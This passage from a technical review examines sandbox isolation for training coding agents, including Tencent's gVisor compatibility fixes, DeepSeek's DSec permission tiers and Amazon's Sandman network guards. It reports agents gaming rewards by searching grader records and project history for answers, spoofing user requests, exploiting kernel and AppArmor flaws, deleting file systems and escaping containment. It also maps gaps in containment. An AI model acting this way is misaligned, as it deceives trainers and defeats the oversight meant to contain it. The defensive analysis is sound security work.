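| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The fixes raised gVisor's overall pass rate by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 1,280 cases. The failures were concentrated in a few software projects, so one fix often resolved hundreds of cases.

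Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor now causes almost no loss of correctness. That is about right, but the overall figure makes gVisor look slightly better than it is. gVisor can't be more faithful to Linux than Linux itself, so its small lead over ordinary containers must come from unreliable tests or differences in the setup. In three collections, gVisor still passed fewer cases than ordinary containers did, about 90 fewer in total, but gains in other collections offset this in the overall figure. Nearly 10,000 cases failed in ordinary containers, and we can't learn much about gVisor from those. Most of the Multi-SWE-RL cases failed in both because Tencent was still adapting its test system to them.

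Because there were so many cases, Tencent used AI agents to compare the logs, read the source code and propose a cause for each difference. Engineers reviewed the proposals. The agents analysed thousands of cases, and the team examined more than 100 in depth.

Some of the differences were bugs in the Sentry. One affected tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open for agents. When a program asks Linux to watch several connections, Linux reports the results in one field and leaves the original request unchanged, but gVisor changed the request too. So tmux kept checking connections it had already closed, and used 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container. Engineers noticed because the cluster's processors were unusually busy. After the fix, tmux's processor use fell to zero.

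In other cases, gVisor lacked features that Linux has. Tests for Syncthing, a program that synchronizes files, failed because gVisor had no system call for copying part of a file. Another Syncthing test waited for a notification that Linux sends when a program empties a file, but gVisor didn't send it. gVisor also lacked some of the files in which programs look for Linux settings and hardware details. More than ten of Tencent's fixes are now part of gVisor.

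Many of the differences came from builds and tests that were unreliable even without gVisor. A test of an Android email app often failed in gVisor because one part of the build was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. The same thing happened in five out of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls only made the collision more likely, and Tencent fixed it by running the cleanup and the tests in separate steps. A test for Jekyll, a website generator, had about a one in three chance of failing in any environment, depending on which tests ran before it. It happened to pass in the ordinary container and fail in gVisor.

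### How a compatibility fault becomes a wrong reward

During training, a compatibility fault can cause a correct answer to be marked as failed, and the learning algorithm then makes the behavior that produced that answer less likely. In ordinary software use, the same fault produces an error that someone can report.

In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a task, four are correct, but two of those fail the tests because they use the file-copying call that gVisor lacked. Under the formula that Amazon used, the four correct attempts would each have received a weight of +1 if graded correctly. Instead, the two that passed get +1.73 and the other six, including the two correct ones that failed, get −0.58. The model learns to avoid a valid system call because of a gap in its sandbox. If all four correct solutions had used the call, every attempt would have received a weight of 0 and the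 model would have learned nothing from the task.

A developer can catch some of these faults by running a known correct solution before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, describes such a check for command-line tasks. The reference solution has to earn full marks in all five runs, and a script that does nothing has to earn zero in all five. A test like Jekyll's, which fails a third of the time, would pass this check only about 13% of the time ((2/3)^5).

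The check can still miss the fault in the file-copying example, because the reference solution might not use the missing call. Reflection acknowledges that reference solutions don't always follow the paths an agent might find, so it also has a strong model attempt the tasks before training. During training on software repairs, it looks for near-identical solutions with different scores and investigates groups in which every attempt failed. Discarding the tasks that fail also limits the model to practising on software that its sandbox supports.

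Faults may even make containment harder, since OpenAI's agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when tools were missing or faulty.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

Tan and colleagues state that gVisor has lower start-up and resource overhead than microVMs, but they report no measurements of start-up time, memory or throughput. Figures from other sources mostly come from different machines and workloads, so they give rough magnitudes but don't support a ranking.

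A microVM starts quickly for a virtual machine, and AWS gives a start-up time below 125 milliseconds for Firecracker's default size. But a sandbox also needs its software and the task's files before an agent can use it. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared containers, commercial hosted sandboxes and ordinary cloud virtual machines. The slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a more realistic task that included copying a repository and running its tests, a cloud virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as a hosted sandbox.

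For attempts with 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, not counting the time the model spent generating text. Over a million attempts, the difference is about 5,300 hours of machine time. All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. The study didn't test gVisor or compare microVMs as a separate category. An operator can avoid much of the start-up delay by keeping sandboxes ready.

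Some developers save time and storage by isolating the sandbox less. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a training system that runs without containers and mostly reuses the host's kernel. Preparing a task took about a quarter as long as with containers, and storing the environments took about 5% as much space.

Memory figures for Firecracker can be misleading. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of AWS's own paper, puts the overhead at about 3 megabytes per microVM, compared with 131 for QEMU, a conventional virtual machine program. That figure excludes the memory used by the guest kernel and the agent's programs, which is far larger. *VenusRL* (2026) describes a system that fitted 905 sandboxes onto a machine with 400 gigabytes of memory, or about 440 megabytes each. The same machine held only about 100 sandboxes with E2B, a product built on Firecracker, because E2B reserved the maximum memory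 each sandbox might need.

VenusRL's gain came mostly from counting the memory that sandboxes actually used, and the rest came from letting them share identical data. gVisor has a similar advantage because it can take memory from the host and return it as needed. However, *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) shows that information can leak between containers or virtual machines through files that the host keeps in shared memory, and gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of such files.

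gVisor's main cost in speed is intercepting system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for a program that only calculates, because its code runs directly on the processor. System calls are slower. According to gVisor (2021), the overhead of a call at the Chinese financial company Ant was about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 in ordinary Linux. A build that made ten million calls would lose about seven seconds.

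File access can slow down more. In a healthcare company's deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor made reading files in sequence 20% to 40% slower. This hardly mattered there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model to respond. Compiling and testing software involves much more file access, and *Sandlock* (2026) singles out build tools as a problem for gVisor in both speed and compatibility. Firecracker doesn't entirely avoid the speed problem, since slow disk access was its main weakness in 2020, but it has fewer compatibility faults because its guest kernel is real Linux.

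### Scoring a sandbox by layer

The word "sandbox" covers all these mechanisms, so it is a poor guide to how well a product contains an agent. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a developer published on a personal blog in March 2026, scores products on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 and a separate score for how finely an operator can adjust it. The first version covers 26 products and is still awaiting community review.

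| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A program with all its user's rights |
| 1 | The agent can ignore the rule | A network setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the rule, and the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can weaken it during the session | An irreversible system-call filter |
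| 4 | The thing to protect or attack isn't in the sandbox | A sandbox with no network device |

gVisor gets a 3 for separation from the host and Firecracker a 4. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, isn't entirely consistent about containers. It tells scorers to give a container 2 unless they have evidence of something stronger, but its table gives 3 to namespaces combined with a system-call filter, which is Docker's default. By that reading, Docker would tie with gVisor.

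In a hypothetical setup, a training sandbox runs in gVisor, cgroups limit its resources, and each rollout gets a new file system. A filter on the host lets the sandbox contact only a package server, whose password the agent can read. The trainer logs every command, but nothing checks whether an action is sensible.

| Layer | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 3 | gVisor |
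| Resource limits | 3 | cgroups on the host |
| Files | 3 | A new file system would get 4, but it can't be stronger than gVisor, which protects it |
| Network | 3 | Filter on the host |
| Credentials | 1 | Readable password, which the taxonomy also scores as 1 for E2B |
| Control over actions | None | The design has no such control |
| Records | 2 | Log of every command |

The guide then rates seven threats using fixed thresholds. Sandbox escape counts as "addressed" if separation from the host scores at least 3 and resource limits score at least 2, and this design meets both thresholds. Data theft is only partly addressed because of the password. Replacing gVisor with Firecracker would raise the first three scores to 4 but wouldn't change any threat rating.

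The taxonomy is most useful for finding a neglected layer. Its author warns that the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. Its scores are less reliable for comparing two products that use the same type of mechanism. Firecracker and libkrun would both get a 4 for separation from the host, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a system-call filter on every thread of Firecracker and none on libkrun's. They also found that E2B's self-hosted version was using a Firecracker build that the company hadn't updated for 399 days. They refuse to combine their own measurements into an overall score because operators have different concerns.

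Most of the published scores are based on documentation. The project offers a test program that runs inside a sandbox and checks the scores directly, although it can't detect monitoring done from outside it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, tried to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, but OpenAI had disclosed too little to score several of the layers. The piece also points out that the taxonomy doesn't measure how quickly anyone notices a problem or what happens after containment fails.

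The example design also counts as protected against an agent moving on to other systems, because its filter permits only one destination, the package server. The taxonomy rates the filter but not what the agent could reach through that server, so the score would be the same if the server had a serious flaw and a connection to the whole internet. The taxonomy also has no layer for the grader, so leaving the reference answers in a folder the agent can read wouldn't lower the sandbox's score.

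## Permission tiers across a platform: DeepSeek's DSec

DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), which Huang and colleagues described in September 2026, is DeepSeek's platform for running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once for many users, some of them agents. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy scores sandboxes individually, but at this scale DeepSeek also has to decide who may create sandboxes, how many they may create, and who may pass those rights on.

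DSec's access controls seem to have grown quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from June, covers the platform in about a page and mentions neither a permission system nor misbehaving agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, lists containing increasingly capable agents as one of the platform's main bottlenecks. The June report's brevity may explain part of the difference.

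### Three million sandboxes a day

DeepSeek divides its machines into scale units. One unit has nearly 160 nodes, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. Its 3 million sandboxes a day average about 35 a second, but a single job can request up to 32,000 at once, and the platform has handled bursts of more than 5,000 a second.

At peak times, one unit runs about 380,000 sandboxes, or roughly 2,400 per node. A node can hold this many because an agent's sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to generate the next action. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average.

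DSec offers four backends, which are different ways of running a sandbox.

| Backend | Typical work | Isolation and cost |
|---|---|---|
| FnCall | Short jobs that keep no state, such as compiling a program | Reuses containers that are already running, so it is the cheapest |
| Container | Software repair and general tool use | Starts quickly but shares a kernel with other containers |
| MicroVM | Security tasks and computer use | Has its own kernel, but needs more memory and starts more slowly |
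| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics and other work that needs a complete operating system | Uses the most resources |

The backend is chosen by the caller, which is the training, evaluation or environment-building software that acts for a researcher. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the caller can switch backends just by changing a parameter. Huang and colleagues stress that the backends still behave differently and that callers are responsible for choosing a suitable one. They describe no check that would stop a caller from running a dangerous task in a weak sandbox, so containing such a task depends partly on the training code.

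In one security task, the agent's attack commands ran in its own container instead of on the separate target machine they were meant for, and they crashed the kernel. Such a crash can also end unrelated rollouts that share the kernel. In a microVM, the agent would probably have crashed only its own guest kernel.

Choosing a stronger backend than a job needs wastes capacity. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single node. At those densities, a job with 32,000 sandboxes would fill 10 nodes with containers but 40 nodes, a quarter of a scale unit, with microVMs. The difference may be smaller in practice, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a little over 2,500 containers per node without a measurable loss of performance.

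FnCall would be a bad choice for an agent that works over many steps, because it tries to delete each job's files when the job ends. The cleanup is only best-effort, so something could remain for the next job, just as holes and buildings remain after MineStudio's fast reset.

DeepSeek runs containers and FnCall jobs inside larger virtual machines to limit the damage from choosing weak isolation. An agent that escaped its container would control the surrounding virtual machine and the other containers in it, but it would also have to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical machine.

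### From request to running sandbox

Suppose a training job requests a container with four processor cores and four gigabytes of memory. The agent will run as root and may download Python packages, and the container should stop after five idle minutes.

The request first goes to the Identity and Access Management (IAM) service, which identifies the caller and checks that it has permission to create sandboxes. A placement engine then rules out nodes that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware, samples a few of the others at random and chooses the least loaded of those. Several copies of the engine work independently, using load figures that may be slightly out of date. If every copy chose the least loaded node in the whole unit, they could all send their sandboxes to the same machine.

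DSec's gateway, the API server, forwards the request to a program on the chosen node. This program checks the node's current load and rejects the request if there isn't enough room, and the placement engine then looks for another node. Otherwise, the program prepares the disk, applies the network rules and starts the container. After that, the API server sends each of the trainer's commands through the node to a small program inside the sandbox, which runs it.

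Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on earlier checks, and the placement engine relies on old information. But its choice is provisional, and the node makes the final decision using current figures. An outdated load figure therefore causes a retry but shouldn't overload the machine.

IAM has to approve every management request, such as deleting a sandbox or changing a user's limits. Huang and colleagues don't say whether it also checks each command that a caller sends to an existing sandbox, which complete mediation would require.

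### One path between the trainer and the sandboxes

DeepSeek runs training and sandboxes on separate networks, connected only through the API server. The trusted GPU servers on the training network hold the model. Some of the sandboxes can connect to outside networks.

Without this separation, an agent that took over its sandbox could try to attack the training servers directly. If it succeeded, it might be able to change its own reward or the model's parameters. The separation also protects the servers from an outsider who breaks into a sandbox over the internet.

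To avoid becoming a bottleneck, the API server keeps no records about individual sandboxes. Each sandbox's ID identifies its node, so any copy of the API server can forward any request, and DeepSeek can add copies as demand grows. Outages can also cause wrong rewards in training, just as compatibility faults can.

With its V4.1 model, DeepSeek moved part of the trusted side onto the sandbox platform. The program that managed each rollout used to run on the GPU servers. DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to free GPUs for other work, and an interruption would end this program while the sandbox kept running. To recover, the trainer had to go through a log of earlier commands and reuse their recorded results.

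DeepSeek now splits the program in two and runs both parts on DSec. The agent's sandbox contains the part that connects the model to its tools. A separate "worker container" manages the sandbox and communicates with the trainer. Both survive an interruption, during which the trainer can pause the sandbox to free memory.

The worker needs some administrator rights, but it now runs on the same platform as the untrusted code. Huang and colleagues don't explain how DSec separates workers from agents' sandboxes. If workers and sandboxes share nodes, the isolation between neighbouring containers has to protect the trainer's controls as well as other agents' work.

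### Projects within projects

An agent that is root inside its sandbox has no special rights on the platform. To create another sandbox or raise a limit, a program needs an IAM identity and a policy that permits the operation.

IAM organizes these rights by project. Each project has policies that specify who may perform which operations, and quotas that limit how much they may use. Projects can contain subprojects, nested to multiple levels. Humans and agents use the same interface and follow the same rules, so an authorized agent can create a subproject, assign it part of the quota and grant other users or agents rights in it. This agent has administrator access within its own subproject, while an agent that is only attempting a task is a guest.

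DeepSeek allows this because delegation has a limit. If R is the set of permissions that an agent holds and G is the set it wants to grant, then IAM requires

G ⊆ R

which means that every permission in G must also be in R. A subproject's policies and quotas must also stay within its parent's limits. Over three levels, this gives

R₃ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₁ and q₃ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₁

where q is the quota at each level. However deep the nesting goes, nobody further down can have a permission that is missing at the top.

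In a hypothetical example, a research team has one agent coordinate the building of practice worlds, and that agent sets up a second agent to test them.

| Level | Holder | Permissions | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research team | Create sandboxes, delete sandboxes, create subprojects, change users' limits | 10,000 sandboxes |
| 2 | Coordinating agent | Create sandboxes, delete sandboxes, create subprojects | 2,000 sandboxes |
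| 3 | Testing agent | Create sandboxes, delete sandboxes | 500 sandboxes |

The coordinator can't let the tester change users' limits, because it doesn't have that permission itself. It also can't give the tester a quota of 3,000, even though the team has 10,000.

Limiting each subproject separately isn't enough, however. The coordinator could create ten subprojects with quotas of 2,000 each. None would exceed its parent's quota, but together they could run 20,000 sandboxes, twice as many as the whole team. The platform therefore also has to limit total use:

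u + (use in all subprojects below) ≤ q

where u is the project's own use. A new sandbox for the tester has to satisfy this at all three levels. If the coordinator's other subprojects were already running 2,000 sandboxes, the tester couldn't start any. Huang and colleagues say that a subproject receives part of its parent's quota, which suggests that DSec has some limit of this kind, but they don't give a formula.

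Cloud platforms often avoid deep nesting. *Unified Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source cloud platform OpenStack, describes two ways to set limits on nested projects. The flat model ignores the hierarchy, so a project with a limit of 20 processor cores can contain one with a limit of 30. The other model compares each child's limit with its parent's and caps the group's total use at the parent's limit, but it allows only two levels. If a parent has a limit of 20 cores and uses 4, and its two children use 8 each, no project in the group can claim another core.

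OpenStack's *Strict Two-Level Limits Enforcement Model* explains why a subproject can't have subprojects of its own. A deeper hierarchy would make it harder for users to find out which limit they hit when a request fails, whereas with two levels they can get help by naming only their project and its parent. The service also has to add up usage across every project in the group on each request. An agent that creates subprojects automatically could make both problems worse, and it isn't clear how DSec tracks usage during a burst of 5,000 new sandboxes a second.

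OpenStack advises against storing a copy of the limits, even though doing so would save time. If a service refreshes its copy once an hour and an administrator lowers a limit just after a refresh, users can exceed the new limit for almost an hour. That could be a problem if the administrator is trying to restrain a misbehaving agent. Even when the service has the current limits, lowering one in OpenStack blocks new requests but leaves existing machines running, so an administrator would have to stop those separately.

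Kubernetes, software for managing clusters of containers, has a similar rule on delegation. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can create a role only if they already hold all of its permissions, unless an administrator has explicitly allowed them to "escalate". Huang and colleagues mention no such exception in DSec.

A permission can also lead to others that aren't on the list. In Kubernetes, a user with the standard "edit" role can't view or change anyone's permissions, but can run a program under any service account in the same namespace, with that account's rights. To apply the subset rule properly, a designer has to include everything that each permission makes possible.

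### Looking for answers and crashing machines

The program that runs commands inside each sandbox also records their output. This is convenient for the trainer, but it puts part of the platform inside the sandbox with the agent. Agents searched the program's records for answers, and some tried to send it requests that appeared to come from a legitimate user. Others tried to tamper with software the program relied on.

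| What agents did | Boundary involved | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Searched platform files and records for answers | Agent and grader | Attempts, with no count of successes |
| Imitated a user's requests to the platform | Agent and the controls of its world | Attempts, with no count of successes |
| Tried to reach protected files after DeepSeek restricted access | Agent and the controls of its world | Corrupted a file system, which shut down |
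| Looked for existing solutions through package servers | Network policy | Obtained code from outside the task's intended sources |
| Searched an entire file system for some text | Sandbox and host | Triggered a kernel bug and a crash |
| Ran a command with endless output | Sandbox and host | Filled tens of gigabytes of storage |

The last two were accidents. Searching for text is ordinary, and the agent had no apparent reason to expect a crash. Neither gave the agent more access.

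*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes deliberate cases in which agents exploited recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in a file-system driver. It doesn't specify what access the agents gained from each flaw. It also reports that package servers leaked answers and that some agents deleted essential programs or entire file systems.

When an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the rollout as failed and sends the training framework a separate "repercussion" signal. This should discourage crashes, including accidental ones. But containers that share a kernel can crash together, so the trainer would need to identify which agent caused the crash to avoid penalizing the others. DeepSeek can limit the problem by keeping different users' sandboxes on separate nodes, but then fewer sandboxes fit on each node.

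The same penalty doesn't affect an agent that finds an answer and leaves everything running. Its work passes the tests and earns a reward. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking only the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

### Rules that apply to root

Under ordinary Linux permissions, a file's owner decides who may read it, and root can usually override that decision. DeepSeek therefore adds rules through AppArmor, a security module in the Linux kernel. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor*, an administrator writes a profile listing which files, network functions and communication channels a program may use. The kernel checks each attempt to use them against the profile and allows or refuses it. The rules also apply to processes with root privileges, according to AppArmor's technical documentation.

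DeepSeek gives each sandbox its own profile. An agent running as root can still install software and change much of the system, but the profile restricts its access to the platform's records and to the channels that carry the trainer's commands. OpenAI's social media task lacked such a safeguard, so the agent controlled the post's timestamp because it controlled the machine.

In a container, the agent's root account doesn't control the kernel that enforces the profile. In a microVM, root has much more power over the guest kernel and might be able to interfere with the rules. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they handle the two backends differently.

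AppArmor also identifies files by their paths, so a rule protects a file's location more directly than its contents. The agent that corrupted the file system was trying to reach protected contents through a different file.

A more basic weakness is that AppArmor is part of the kernel, so a kernel bug can defeat it. During V4.1's training, agents exploited flaws including a memory error in AppArmor, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. That error was already publicly known, so DeepSeek's defence depends partly on how quickly it installs updates. The defence also depends on the virtual machine around the containers, which should still confine an agent that has taken over their kernel.

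### Network rules that change during a task

DeepSeek controls network access with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. Each sandbox has its own eBPF filter, which rejects traffic unless its address, port and protocol match an allowlist. The training framework writes the list, and the node applies it when it creates the sandbox.

The framework can also change the list while the sandbox is running. A task might allow Python packages during setup, nothing while the agent works, and a test service at the end.

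But the filter can't control what an approved service sends back. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in an old version of a library may be able to download a newer version with the fix from an approved package server. DeepSeek's agents did install newer releases to look for existing solutions. At OpenAI, an approved package server became a way to reach the internet.

### Separate accounts for builders

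*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how several agents build each of DeepSeek's coding tasks. One checks that a software project can run in a container and that tests can verify the result, then chooses a starting point and decides what the tests should cover. A second sets up the project, writes the task description, removes traces of the solution and packages everything. Other agents then attempt the task. An independent inspector reviews their attempts and looks for errors and opportunities to cheat, and a repair agent fixes any problems before the task is checked again.

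DSec packages a world by saving the builder's changes to the disk. This turns a working session directly into a reusable world, but it would also save leftover build data, so DeepSeek has to delete that data first. Separate accounts wouldn't protect an answer left on the disk, because the agent attempting the task is allowed to read its own disk.

The separate accounts address a risk that bounded delegation would leave open. The research team in the earlier example may have permission both to read reference answers and to run agents on tasks. It could grant both permissions to one agent without breaking the subset rule, and that agent could then look up the answers to its own tasks. Using different accounts for builders and for the agents working on tasks keeps the two permissions apart.

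DeepSeek also trains its model to build tasks and rewards it for making them difficult and correct, so builders may learn to game their rewards too. For example, a faulty test makes a task very difficult, and a builder could earn a high score for difficulty unless the correctness check caught the fault. The inspector helps guard against this, but it is also an agent and can make mistakes. DeepSeek re-examines tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, which gives it another chance to find problems the inspector missed.

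### Performance tests but no security tests

Huang and colleagues say their access controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defense against destructive behavior, such as triggering kernel bugs. They expect to keep strengthening DSec as models change.

The DSec experiments measured performance on a 10-node test cluster, comparing ways of loading software, combining disk images, saving memory and sharing processors. In one test, a burst of 8,192 containers finished its tasks in about 35 minutes when each container loaded data as needed, but took more than an hour when each had to download everything first.

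The DSec evaluation doesn't cover the access controls, so there are no figures for how often agents looked for answers, or how often they succeeded, before and after DeepSeek introduced the AppArmor rules. AppArmor records the requests it refuses, so DeepSeek could count many of the blocked attempts. Successful attempts would be harder to count because they can look like ordinary correct solutions.

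## Separating neighbouring sandboxes: Amazon's Sandman

Unlike DeepSeek, Amazon has published checks of its access controls. Its engineers tested some of these controls on live sandboxes and found two faults in Sandman, the service that creates Amazon's training sandboxes. An unrelated workload on the same cluster could send commands to sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, and six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could all reach the internet.

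### How one rollout can affect another

Training compares attempts at the same task, so tampering with one score also changes what the model learns from the others. Amazon samples eight attempts per task. If four succeed and four fail, each success has a weight of +1 and each failure a weight of −1. Suppose a neighbour damages the files of one successful attempt, which then fails its tests. Its weight drops to −0.77, so training discourages a correct solution. The weights of the other three successes rise to +1.29.

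A rollout can also affect later ones through what it leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the project history from earlier attempts. Leftover files and exhausted memory can instead make several attempts fail together. In both cases the attempts are not independent, so running more of them adds less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

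### Three million sandboxes on a shared cluster

Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, which used up to 432 GPUs at once. Amazon had first tried its own managed service for running code, but it didn't support custom software images and by default allowed only 1,000 sessions at a time. Sandman instead creates ordinary containers on a Kubernetes cluster shared with other workloads.

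Each container includes a small command service that runs commands and edits files for the agent. The service keeps one session open throughout the rollout, so background programs continue to run between commands. The rest of Sandman runs inside the training job. One part creates and deletes sandboxes, and an optional part keeps spare ones ready.

A sandbox normally gets two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. At that size, one of the cluster's machine types can hold 21 sandboxes, which share a kernel with each other and with any other containers on the machine.

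Sandboxes on different machines can still interfere with each other, because they depend on the same services for approval and network addresses. One group of runs requested 1.8 sandboxes a second on average but 132 in its busiest second. Yan and colleagues report that an evaluation with no limit on its request rate once overwhelmed the approval service and disrupted other jobs. Each program that creates sandboxes now limits its own rate, but no limit covers all of them, so several jobs could each stay within their limits and still overload the service. Similarly, DeepSeek's subprojects could exceed a team's quota if the platform checked them only one at a time.

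### Commands from an unrelated workload

Blocking a sandbox's outgoing connections doesn't stop other programs from connecting to it. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* treats outbound and inbound isolation as separate settings. Earlier versions of Sandman blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes, but their command services accepted requests without a password from any program that could reach them.

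In a live check, an unrelated container used this to run commands in sandboxes on other machines. In a grading sandbox, that access would have been enough to change the reward. Yan and colleagues tested only their own containers and observed no misuse, but they didn't audit past runs for it, and the command service doesn't log requests.

None of October's four groups of training runs had inbound protection. In the last two groups, the block on outgoing traffic would still have stopped agents from contacting neighbouring sandboxes. The first two groups, with about 293,000 sandboxes, had no such block, so an agent there might have been able to send commands to another agent's sandbox or to a grader's.

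Amazon now requires every request to a command service, except health checks, to include a secret token unique to each sandbox. An agent that learned its own sandbox's token couldn't use it on a neighbour. Amazon also added an inbound guard that accepts connections only from the trainer's containers and the machine that hosts the sandbox. An unrelated workload would therefore need both the right token and an approved address, like the lock with two keys on Saltzer and Schroeder's list.

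An outbound guard blocks all outgoing traffic except replies and traffic within the sandbox. Temporary setup containers install both guards before the command service starts. The setup containers have the Linux privilege needed to change network rules, but the command service's container doesn't, so an agent can't remove the guards even though it runs as root.

Creating a single sandbox took a median of 3.7 seconds with both guards and 2.2 seconds without them. Over an average run of 26,000 sandboxes, the extra 1.5 seconds adds up to nearly 11 hours, but most of this waiting happens in parallel. In a burst of 10,000 requests, all the sandboxes were ready after 315 seconds with both guards, compared with 237 to 282 seconds without them. Waiting for agents' sandboxes took up at most 0.9% of training time in the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, although those runs mostly lacked the inbound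 guard. The two guards therefore seem to add little to training time.

### Six sandboxes with a false label

Sandman labels some sandboxes as denying outgoing traffic. The label is just text attached to the container, so something else has to block the traffic. In a separate check, all six sandboxes with this label reached the internet. Only a modified version of Sandman installed the guard that blocks outgoing traffic, and a different version had created these six.

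These sandboxes had the network policy's label but not its guard, so they gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. They were test sandboxes for checking known solutions, and Yan and colleagues report no harm. The other 2,540 labelled sandboxes all had the guard, so someone who inspected ten labelled sandboxes at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Sandman now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the guard. Kubernetes allows a similar mistake. An administrator can create a network policy on a cluster with no software to enforce it, and the policy then has no effect.

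Another safeguard is to test each sandbox directly. Before grading, Amazon's current version checks the sandbox's internet access, processor and memory limits, and several other settings against what the job declared. In a trial on 240 sandboxes, this check caught every deliberately wrong time limit and also found sandboxes with 8 gigabytes of memory where the job had declared 16, or the reverse. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on another system for training coding agents, describes a start-up test that tries to contact an address the network rules should block and fails the rollout if anything answers.

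A different control in the same system once failed unnoticed for 240 training steps. This control deletes the later history of a software project, which contains the real fix for the bug the agent has to repair. The system let rollouts continue when the deletion failed. It now checks that the later history is gone.

Agents learn to use such openings. In a run without the deletion, the share of rollouts in which the agent looked at the later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This is the clearest measurement so far of how training reinforces a shortcut, since DeepSeek gave no rates for its agents' searches and OpenAI described an increase in only one run.

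### What each boundary leaves open

Yan and colleagues list what Sandman's current boundaries protect and what they don't.

| Boundary | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Ordinary container without special privileges | Shared kernel, root user, no system-call filter, no user namespace, writable system files |
| Outgoing traffic | Outbound guard, which blocks traffic if it fails | Sandboxes without the guard |
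| Incoming traffic | Token and inbound guard | No record of past requests |
| Cloud metadata service | Outbound guard | Sandboxes without the guard |

The first row has the most serious gaps. Amazon's containers lack Docker's default system-call filter, so an agent can try calls that the filter would block. They also lack a user namespace, which would make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it, so an agent that escaped would be root on the host.

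The metadata service gives programs on a cloud machine information about that machine, which can include temporary credentials. Amazon found that unguarded sandboxes could get the tokens needed to query this service, but deliberately didn't test whether they could then obtain credentials. The first two groups of training runs in October were exposed. The outbound guard blocks this access, but unguarded workloads elsewhere on the cluster remain exposed.

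Yan and colleagues don't claim that Sandman protects against a malicious neighbour. Even on a cluster that only Amazon's own teams use, that neighbour could be an agent. DeepSeek's agents exploited published kernel flaws during training, and an Amazon agent that did the same could take over every container on its machine. The tokens and guards wouldn't prevent this, because the kernel enforces the guards and can read the memory that holds the tokens.

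Stronger isolation would also have drawbacks. MicroVMs have hosting limits, which were one reason Tencent avoided them. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman's outbound guard uses, so switching to gVisor could strengthen the boundary with the host but weaken the network boundary. Amazon would probably have to move the guard outside the sandbox before switching.

### Deleting the right sandbox

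A trainer that cancels a request for a sandbox can leave one behind, because the cluster may still finish creating it. If the trainer tries again, there are then two sandboxes. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the job's final clean-up, at least 4,181 more than its agents could have been using. Sandman now waits for each request to finish and then keeps the sandbox for later use or deletes it.

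Cleaning up after a failed request can delete another job's sandbox. When a request to create a sandbox fails, the cluster may have created it anyway, and deleting any sandbox with the requested name would remove it. But the request may have failed because another job was already using that name. Amazon tested a version that always deleted after an error, and in this situation it removed the other job's sandbox in all 40 trials. Sandman therefore gives each request a unique identifier and deletes a sandbox only if the identifier matches. With this check, the other job's sandbox survived all 40 trials.

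### Why undoing file changes isn't enough

Creating a new sandbox for every task is the simplest way to prevent leftovers from earlier tasks, but it takes time. Reusing a sandbox requires restoring everything the last task changed. If a program edits a settings file and then starts a web server, restoring only the file leaves the server running with the edited settings. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, treats files and running processes as parts of one state, because restoring either one alone leaves them inconsistent.

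Even a complete restoration covers only the sandbox. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a way to copy whole workspaces during training, points out that this method can't undo effects on outside services. If an agent left a note on a shared server, it would still be there for the next agent.

Amazon allows reuse only for grading sandboxes. When Sandman creates one, it records a baseline of what graders tend to change, including the project's files, installed packages, system and home folders, time zone and running processes. After each grading, Sandman compares the sandbox with the baseline, restores what has changed and checks again. If the restoration fails, Sandman deletes the sandbox. The comparison takes a median of a quarter to half a second.

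Amazon tested each method on 787 gradings, some of which followed planted leftovers. Resetting only the project's files produced 64 wrong results, while the baseline check produced none. That is good evidence that the check works for the kinds of leftovers Amazon planted, but by default it ignores shared memory and files deep inside installed packages.

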